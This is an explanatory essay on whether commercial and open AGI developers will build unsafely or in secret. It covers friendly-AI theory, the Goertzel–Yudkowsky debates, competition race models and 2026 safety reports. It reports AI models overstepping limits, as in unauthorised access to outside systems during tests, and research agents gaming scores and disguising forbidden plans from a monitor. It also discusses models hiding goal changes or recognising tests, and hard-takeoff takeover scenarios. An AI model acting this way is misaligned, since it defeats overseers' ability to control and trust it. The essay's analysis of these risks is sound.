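# Will for-profit and open projects build AGI secretly or unsafely? The case for and against

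## The question, its terms and its origin

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A few large companies, along with smaller firms and open-source groups, are trying to build one. Since the early 2000s, people have argued over whether these builders will take enough care and whether outsiders will be able to see what they are doing.

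Who builds AGI matters because the builder makes decisions that put other people at risk, but would bear only a small part of the loss if something went wrong. A firm that sells a faulty kettle mostly hurts its own customers, who can sue. A failure in a very capable AI system could hurt people who never bought it or heard of it, and in the worst outcomes discussed in this debate, no courts would remain to hear their claims. Secrecy matters because regulators, rival researchers and journalists can object only to what they can see, and they need to see it while there is still time to change course.

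### Friendly and unfriendly AI

The words "Friendly" and "unFriendly" come from the early papers of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in any AI system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers only what the system does, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human friendship inside it.

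"Benefit" is harder to define, and Yudkowsky admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty answers. He settled for requiring that a definition of friendliness match human intuitions at least where those intuitions agree. For example, he guessed that 95% of people would call it unfriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. This test is enough for most of the argument about AGI developers, because the outcomes people fear from them are about that extreme.

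The mathematical example also shows how the word "unfriendly" can mislead by suggesting hostility. A system that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle a theorem does not hate anyone. Yet *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article of the same year, set "unFriendly" beside "hostile" and pointed to the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, explains more clearly that an unfriendly AI may destroy people as a side effect of trying to do something else. LessWrong keeps the term for superintelligences, systems far beyond human ability, and treats weaker AGIs as neither friendly nor unfriendly. A broader usage works better for a question about AGI developers. A Friendly AI is an advanced AI that acts for human benefit, and an unfriendly AGI is one that does not, whether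 or not anyone intended harm.

### Kinds of project and kinds of secret

A for-profit project is an AGI effort whose owners or investors expect a financial return. An open project publishes its code, research or model weights for others to use. Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model, even if the developer keeps the training data and methods private. Several projects are both for-profit and open.

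Secret development is AGI work about which outsiders lack some important knowledge. They may not know that the project exists. They may use a company's products every day without knowing what its unreleased model can do. They may know what the model can do but not how the company trained it, or know both but not how often it misbehaved in testing. A project's existence, capabilities, methods and safety record are separate secrets, so the answer to whether anyone is building AGI in secret could be different for each.

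The last term, neglect of safety, means that a developer spends less on preventing harm than the risk to everyone warrants. It describes the project rather than the machine. Neglect is hard to establish because judging the spending requires an estimate of the risk. Two people who agree on a developer's entire budget can still disagree about whether it neglects safety if one thinks the chance of disaster is one in ten and the other thinks it is one in a million.

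### Three claims that come apart

People who worry about AGI developers often make three claims together: that the developers are careless, that they work in secret and that what they build will be harmful. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

A university group could put everything online, including its code, training runs and meeting minutes, but spend nothing on checking what its system might do. If the system turned out by luck to be helpful and harmless, the group would have built a Friendly AI openly while neglecting safety.

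A project can be completely secret without neglecting safety or producing an unfriendly AGI. A hypothetical company of forty people tells nobody it exists, but it spends half its budget on testing and lets its reviewers stop any training run. They do so twice, and the system the company eventually builds benefits people.

An AGI could be unfriendly even if nobody was careless or secretive. Suppose a public laboratory lets inspectors in, spends as much on safety as anyone could reasonably ask and follows the best methods in the field. If those methods rest on an error that no one has noticed, the system could still do great harm.

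Invented cases can show only that the claims are logically separate. In practice they may well go together, since carelessness ought to raise the odds of a harmful system, and a hidden project has fewer people who might catch a mistake. But those are claims about causes and frequencies, and they need separate evidence. Evidence that a company keeps its methods private, for example, does not by itself show that the company is careless.

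A real example of the same separation in the early literature is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky wrote that when Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that a "hard takeoff" (a sudden runaway of self-improvement) happened to be impossible, and that as far as he knew, nobody had regarded the program as a risk at all. He found this disturbing and contrasted it with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Eurisko harmed nobody. Whether Lenat neglected safety depends on how large the risk looked at the time, and a reader who puts that risk at zero will conclude that he put the right amount of effort into safety.

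Yudkowsky, who was among those worried about unsafe AGI, defended secrecy in one scenario because he thought it would be safer. If a project found itself in the middle of a hard takeoff while the public was still likely to panic at the news, he wrote, it should call the Institute's specialist on friendliness, and the specialist should tell nobody else, including Yudkowsky.

### From theory to startups

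In 2001, Yudkowsky had already distinguished commercial from non-profit builders. He argued that a non-profit such as his own could add safeguards long before the system needed them. Researchers in a company might have little say over how much time or money went to friendliness, and the company might not want a very scrupulous machine, such as a data-mining system that argued with the chief executive about layoffs. For firms that seriously expected their AI to pass the human level, he recommended only that they build each structural safeguard one step before it became necessary and do the tenth of the work on the machine's values that gives nine tenths of the function. He was reasoning about how firms would behave without evidence from any firm's record, and he was hardly a neutral judge, since his institute's stated goal at the time was to create a self-improving AI.

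Ben Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, reported that the Institute's research group was doing no practical AGI work. The group's concern was that an AGI without something like a proof of friendliness would very probably end the human race, and he explained that anyone who fully accepted this should neither build one nor publish theory on how to. Goertzel did not accept it and was building AGI himself. Two years earlier he had founded the open-source project OpenCog with seed money from his company Novamente and from the Institute itself. He thought responsible development meant working "carefully and openly" and learning from early systems as they appeared. Commenters on his blog told him that this amounted to killing everyone. The dispute fits the definition of neglect fairly well, since Goertzel and his critics agreed on what he was doing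 but disagreed about how dangerous it was. Goertzel also complained about visibility, saying that his own sketch of a provably safe design was closer to the goal than anything the Institute had made public.

The conversation that best shows the state of the argument took place by phone on 10 May 2011. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, whether the Institute's work was of any use. Dario Amodei, then a young scientist and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released an edited transcript and the six weeks of emails that followed.

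Amodei suggested that Google or Facebook might come up with insights that changed everyone's idea of what intelligent systems are. Tallinn thought large companies were unlikely to produce such insights, with the possible exception of Google, which he said was working on AGI. He thought neuroscientists and AGI startups were more likely sources. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He also gave at least a 10% chance of AGI being created within two decades, a figure that Karnofsky did not find unreasonable. For the purposes of the emails, Tallinn defined AGI more strictly than usual, as a system better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself.

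Tallinn worried that so many developers had never thought about the problem. Those who worked on narrow AI (systems for one kind of task) were usually unaware of it, he wrote, and he could often trace the awareness he did find to the Institute. He knew of between two and five safety-conscious research groups. This is thin evidence, one man's impression from an unstated number of conversations, and Tallinn himself gave a counter-example. Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Profit was hardly part of Tallinn's complaint, since he wanted many more careful groups, "be they commercial or not".

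Karnofsky had a more favourable view of developers. He expected an AGI to work like Google Maps, which proposes a route but does not drive the car, and he thought people would connect such a system to the world only once they were very confident that it was safe. Tallinn replied that if several groups each had such a system, competition would put each group under enormous pressure to make its own the most powerful and to cut the time it spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but doubted that it mattered much, because the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win outright. He called this the "basement AI" scenario. Karnofsky, the sceptic of the two, was therefore the one who took seriously the possibility of a small group getting there first. He feared a greedy owner with an obedient machine, a danger that research on friendliness would do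 little to reduce.

Amodei objected more fundamentally. He thought "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different, and that the steps people took to defuse it might set it off.

Karnofsky and Amodei returned to the question with Yudkowsky in October 2013, in a meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky said that a project would need far more concern, from the ground up, than he then saw in any AI project. Amodei guessed that Google would be the one to build a visual system on a par with the human cortex, within 10 or 20 years.

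### Who builds frontier systems in late 2026

Tallinn's guess has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic began as startups, and DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, was a startup led by the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis before Google bought it. Tallinn's diagnosis of ignorance has held up less well, at least for the people at the top. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Amodei spoke of "very real risks" on the day his company went public. The accusation has changed accordingly, and the article also mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy organisations alleges that Anthropic and other developers *knowingly* built models capable of catastrophic harm.

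The frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable models of their time, differ in legal form. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a company that pledges to balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. It has also been a listed company since 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion and left it worth about $2 trillion. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that a special class of stock gives Amodei and six other co-founders 50.1% of the votes, and that a separate body, the long-term benefit trust, can elect or remove a majority of the board but does not run the company from day to day. The pledge is loose, since the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

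OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation but is not yet publicly traded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has moved the listing to 2027 and called the autumn of 2026 an "ill-advised moment" for one (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Alphabet, which owns Google and its Gemini models, and Meta are ordinary listed companies. The rocket company SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, joined them on the stock market in June 2026.

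The term "open-weight developer" describes what a developer publishes, not who owns it. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France are the most often mentioned, and Meta made its reputation in AI partly by giving away the weights of its Llama models. All three are companies. In 2010 an open AGI project meant something like OpenCog, which had a few programmers and seed money. The open projects near the frontier in 2026 mostly have investors or a parent company, so much of any argument about for-profit developers applies to them too.

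## Unfriendly AGI and the neglect of safety

Concluding that a careless developer's AGI will be harmful requires some view of how AGIs turn out when their builders take no special care. If such systems are nearly always harmless, a careless project will probably do no harm. If they are nearly always lethal, carelessness is fatal, but ordinary diligence may be too. A developer's habits matter most between these extremes, where more testing or better training changes the odds. In the early 2010s, the Singularity Institute and its critics were largely arguing about where in this range AGI would fall.

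### Goertzel's reconstruction

Goertzel's 2010 essay contains a compact version of the case for the lethal extreme, although he wrote the essay to reject it. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument laid out anywhere, so he assembled one from ideas he had often met around the Institute. It has four premises:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. It might ignore them completely and reuse their molecules for something else.
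2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

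On these premises, anyone who builds an advanced AGI without such a proof will probably end the human race by accident. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the argument applies equally to every builder without a proof, whether it spends half its budget on safety or nothing. It therefore gives no special reason to fear companies or open-source groups, except that they are the ones building AGI.

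Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible but was not convinced of it. He suggested that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that discourages squashing other minds, though he was no surer of this than of its opposite. In a LessWrong thread on the essay, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one reader went further, arguing that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy because an agent without it loses the gains from long-term cooperation. Others invoked comparative advantage, the economic result that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. Their opponents replied that this result assumes you cannot take your trading partner apart and build a better one, and that dealing with a slow partner takes less effort than doing the job yourself. Both assumptions might fail for a superintelligence, so the appeal to trade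 offers little reassurance.

The premise about random minds has a different weakness, because developers do not pick minds at random. They choose the training data, reward some behaviour and discard versions they dislike. The rarity of friendly minds among all possible minds matters only to the extent that this process misses its target. The argument therefore depends heavily on fragility, the claim that a near miss is as bad as a wide one.

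Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile. He wrote that they have changed a great deal, already take many forms, and will keep changing alongside AGI and other technology. This is a fair answer to the fear that any drift in values is fatal, but a weaker one to the fear that programmers will underestimate how complicated human values are and build in a crude version. People shared most of their instincts throughout past changes in values, and a machine with a crude version of those values might lack whatever kept the changes within bounds.

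Goertzel said a hard takeoff was possible but that he could not estimate the odds with any confidence. He thought it very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's September report on its tests of the model, describes the model as far from able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development for any sustained period. These findings fit Goertzel's expectation so far, but they are weak evidence about later stages, because self-reinforcing progress can look slow until shortly before it becomes fast.

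Goertzel had no strong sense of how a takeoff would end if it began from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He expected the outcome to depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems. He thought that showing something frightening could happen fell well short of showing that it was likely. His critics wanted the burden of proof reversed, because a mistake could not be undone.

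He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a program depends on assumptions about the physical machine that runs it, and physicists may revise the theories behind those assumptions. Nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. His own candidate for a provably safe design, GOLEM, needed far too much computation to build. If he was right, a developer without a proof has not skipped an available precaution, though it might still be neglecting safety by going ahead.

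Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Humanity would then use the resulting theory to decide what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. This plan works only if early systems resemble later ones in the ways that matter and people are able to stop. Yet in the same essay Goertzel wrote that humanity was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. He seems not to have noticed the tension, or not to have minded it because he thought stopping would also harm people, since some were dying of diseases that an AGI might cure.

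Neither side thought the future was safe. In January 2012, the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened a written debate with Goertzel by listing points on which they seemed to agree. One was that humans are on a risky course in general (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). They disagreed about whether care without a proof of safety could do much to reduce that risk.

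### Would imperfect safeguards help?

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala challenged the Institute's strategy on the same point in January 2013. They argued that projects free of the safety constraint would finish first, so a perfect theory of friendliness would arrive too late to affect the AGI that mattered. They concluded that imperfect safeguards that hurried projects could use were worth having. Researchers have since built a formal race model of the competitive pressure they described.

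Yudkowsky replied that a scheme that seems 40% likely to work usually has a chance close to zero. An AGI that improves itself will modify itself many times. If each modification has a small, independent chance *p* of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals remain intact after *n* modifications is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.001, this chance drops below one half after 693 modifications and to about 0.0045% after 10,000.

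The same formula also gives the failure rate needed for a given chance of survival. To have a 40% chance of surviving 10,000 modifications, a scheme must fail less than once in about 10,900 modifications. Someone who says "this might work, call it 40%" is unlikely to have evidence for a failure rate that low, and may never have thought about the rate. Yudkowsky's reply is good as a warning about casual estimates.

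It is weaker as a general proof that imperfect safeguards are worthless, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The figures below all use 10,000 modifications.

| Assumption | Chance of no lasting failure |
|---|---|
| Each step has an independent 0.001 chance of failure, and nobody corrects failures | 0.005% |
| The same, but checks catch and reverse 90% of failures | 37% |
| The same, but checks catch and reverse 99% of failures | 90% |
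| The chance of failure shrinks with practice, to 0.001/*n* at the *n*th step | 99% |
| The method as a whole has a 40% chance of being sound, and a sound method never fails | 40% |

The last row describes a different kind of doubt, in which an engineer may be unsure whether a method is right but believes that, if it is, it will hold at every step. Repetition doesn't change a 40% estimate of that sort. Yudkowsky was looking for such a method because he wanted a design that removed the recurring chance of failure altogether. But if that one method is unsound, every system that relies on it can fail for the same reason.

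It is harder to judge whether failures would go uncorrected, but one set of incidents is relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

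So the company did find the failures, in one case about seven months late. That delay may be tolerable while humans make the modifications and can retrain or withdraw a model, but in a hard takeoff, finding a failure that late would be useless. A system whose goals had changed might also try to hide the change, which would lower the share of failures caught. The assumption that failures go uncorrected therefore depends a good deal on how fast the takeoff would be, a question Goertzel raises.

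The incidents also bear on whether the failure rate stays constant. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive released models and guessed that updated training was responsible. If so, the rate can fall from one generation to the next when people learn from the mistakes. It is unknown whether the rate would also fall when a system modifies itself, and it could rise if the changes became larger and harder to check.

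Testing before release can work, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal safety tests. But Anthropic admitted that its own pre-release audits had not detected misalignment as severe as these incidents revealed, even though the company does a great deal of checking by the standards of 2010.

### Automated repair of known failures

The best recent evidence for Fox and Sotala's side is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other AI models. They chose ten alignment failures, which are behaviours that depart from what a model's developers or users intend. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a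 task is scored).

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The monitor rejected methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used the test data.

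The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. If a model scored 0.4 at first and 0.7 after training, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. They kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to see whether the improvement carried over.

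It did for all ten failures, and the methods taken forward also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception they averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. That comparison favors the agents, because they could make around 150 attempts and keep the best, whereas the humans had up to eight hours to design a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' best method for deception beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

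The agents' cost may matter more to the question of neglect than the contest does. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Anthropic has also released the software for others to use on their own models. A developer in a hurry can therefore reduce some known failures cheaply, which is close to what Fox and Sotala asked for.

The ten reported methods probably make a model somewhat less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that the check could only detect drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop for all ten looks more like a real loss, which a commercial developer might not want to accept.

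The experiment that came closest to present practice used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The training used only about 2,400 examples. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, though, so Sonnet 5 did not start from nothing.

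These results concern failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and the failures that worried the Singularity Institute were of this kind. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment also doesn't test Yudkowsky's arithmetic, because no model changed itself thousands of times in succession. It shows that inexpensive, imperfect care measurably improves present models, including ones well short of AGI, but leaves open whether those improvements would last in a system able to rewrite itself.

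The agents also misbehaved. A second round of monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it imitated the format of a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan (some attempts fell into more than one group). None became a reported method. The rate is modest, but these agents were doing safety research, and the monitors depended partly on the agents writing down what they were doing, which Anthropic warns future models might not do.

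### What a "low" risk rating covers

A developer's overall judgement of its models depends on more than benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, at "very low" and found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. Two months later, in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The wording became less reassuring even though the models' measured behaviour improved over the same summer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model had the best results of any so far on the company's automated behavioural audit and was much less likely than recent models to act outside the limits it was given. Both assessments may be right, because risk depends on what a model can do as well as on how often it misbehaves.

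When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that surround the released product, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. It also helped with legitimate and dual-use security work at the highest rate. Goertzel said in 2010 that he worried a lot more about nasty people using early AGIs for destruction than about hard takeoffs. A model can pass an audit of its own conduct and still help such people, so safety depends partly on the filters that the developer puts around it.

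Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the detailed case for the "low" rating. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the training its current models received, and the results of its alignment tests. It rates the conclusion from each as "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to "very unlikely" if they are at least partly independent, so this argument relies on independence much as Yudkowsky's did, although here the assumption favours safety. If models behave well in tests because they recognise them as tests, the track record of earlier models and the results for the current ones would be misleading for the same reason, and having both would add little. Anthropic lists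 as a limitation of the report that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight and say they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning but cannot check the underlying experiments.

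Even if the rating is correct, it would not apply to an AGI. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Skilled humans can deceive their employers and hide what they are doing, and an AGI would be at least as capable. A developer making the same argument about an AGI would have to drop that claim and rely much more on evidence about what the system is trying to do.

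## Competition between developers

A developer can know what its safeguards lack and still decline to stop and fix them, because a rival might use the time to get ahead. Tallinn described this pressure to Karnofsky in 2011, and it lay behind Fox and Sotala's warning in 2013 that projects free of safety constraints would finish first. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Making an AI system safer costs a developer time, money or capability.
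2. The first developer to reach a given level of AI gains much more than those who follow.
3. Rival developers cannot bind one another to a standard of care or check whether the others are keeping to it.
4. No customer, court or regulator punishes a shortfall in safety soon enough to change the developer's decision.

If all four hold, each developer will spend less on safety than it would have spent without competitors, even if they would all prefer that everyone spent more. The argument does not require developers to be greedy or ignorant of the risks. A government laboratory seeking a military advantage, an open-source group seeking credit, and a developer that discusses the risks publicly would all face the same pressure.

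The conclusion only compares a developer in a race with one that has no rivals, and a developer without rivals might spend too little on safety or more than enough. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders even before competition worsens the problem, because society suffers more from such harm than the company does. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, which covers most of the case for and against each premise.

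### Do the premises hold?

Developing AI safely takes extra work, including testing, more careful selection of data and research into a system's social effects. Askell and colleagues add that a company may have to accept worse performance, as when it limits the speed of a self-driving car, or give up a product entirely, such as a facial recognition system that would threaten civil liberties. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in 2026 after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

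Against this, some safety work is cheap, as Anthropic's $4-an-hour research agents showed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, also claims that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. That may well be true, but the premise requires only that the same money, staff and chips would have produced more speed if used for something else, since chips that are running monitors, for example, can't train the next model at the same time.

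The premise about being first is less certain. A leader can keep its methods secret, hire scarce researchers before others do and make it inconvenient for customers to switch. But a later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the law is settled. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these late-mover advantages often outweigh the leader's, and they present their own analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also doubt that the race has a definite end. If developers are competing to stay ahead indefinitely, a leader that spends a month on safety loses about a month of its lead. If the first AGI improves itself in a hard takeoff, the same delay could lose it the whole race. The premise therefore depends on how fast a takeoff would be.

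Rivals in other industries have tried to hold each other to safety standards, with mixed results. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and most observers consider it a success. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, has a poorer reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear body works better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. This is encouraging for regulation, but less so for promises that companies make to each other. Compliance would also be harder to check in AI than in nuclear power, because there is no agreed way to measure how safe a neural network is. A company could therefore fall below the standard without meaning to, or without its rivals being able to tell.

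The last premise conflicts with much ordinary experience. Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping trials, because customers, courts and regulators have made selling unsafe drugs expensive. Safety can be a selling point for AI as well. A bank has good reason to prefer an AI agent that does not lie about what it did with the accounts, and a developer that sells a reckless agent can expect to lose the bank's business.

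But customers pay for the safety they can see. They can't inspect a model, and learning from failures after release works only if people survive the failures and can undo them. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it doesn't factor in any loss beyond that. Developers will therefore face much stronger market pressure to make their products reliable in everyday use than to prevent a rare catastrophe. The premise is too strong for AI products in general, but it seems about right for the outcomes people in this debate fear most.

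### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument into a mathematical game in which *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

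A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures what a team would lose by coming second as a share of what it would lose in a disaster, so a company that expects to go bankrupt if a competitor wins could have a high *e* without any ill will.

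Suppose team A has capability 0.8 and team B has 0.5, and both know these figures. A's lead is 0.3. Suppose also that enmity is 0.5 and A starts with complete safety.

A's score is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. B can beat that score by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it lets A win. B therefore cuts its precautions, and A has to cut its own to stay ahead.

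A and B stop cutting safety when A's safety level reaches 0.6. To win from there, B would have to go below 0.3, which would give it a payoff of at most 0.3. Letting A win also gives B 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B gains nothing by cutting further.

In general, if the leader has safety level *s* and a lead of Δ, the second team can win with a level just under *s* − Δ. This benefits the second team whenever *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore settles at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. Raising enmity to 1 lowers the safety level to 0.3 and increases the chance of disaster to 70%.

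A wins in both cases, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, so competition has changed only how dangerous the AI is. The danger also depends heavily on the size of the lead. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the overall chance of disaster when teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. The percentages below come from their formulas with *μ* = 1, which means the largest possible difference in capability counts as much as dropping all precautions.

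| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column. The reason is clearest when the teams have no information. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk of disaster from its own AI matters only if the team wins, and with five teams it wins one time in five. A team with more rivals therefore gives less weight to the damage its own carelessness might do.

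However, extra competitors make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Once teams can compare themselves, a leader with a close rival has a reason to take risks. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the circumstances. Knowing everyone's is safer with two teams and enmity of 0.5, but more dangerous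 if *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, where the risk is 42% compared with 33%.

This result applies only to information about how capable each team is, so it is not a general case for secrecy. A team could, at least in principle, publish its safety tests without revealing how close it is to AGI. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach an agreement, which bears on whether disclosure could be a remedy.

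### What the result depends on

Nobody has measured *e* or *μ* for the AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. They follow from strong assumptions. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. There is one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Teams can't make agreements, no regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and a safer AI benefits its maker only by making disaster less likely. Adding a regulator or customers who prefer safer AI would generally lower the danger. Allowing losing teams to cause disasters would raise it, and may better match an industry in which several companies sell similar models.

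A common reply to the competition argument is that a disaster would hurt the developer too. The race model already accounts for this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and notes that every firm gets a payoff of 0 in a disaster. The teams in the model cut corners anyway. The reply still has some force, because a developer that thinks a disaster would be ten times worse than losing the race has an enmity of only 0.1. If its rivals think the same, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. In this model, fear of disaster restrains a race if the teams fear disaster much more than losing.

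In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures spend more and move more slowly, while those who skip them bear the resulting risk themselves. That fits a product scandal fairly well, but an AGI disaster would probably also harm people outside the company that caused it.

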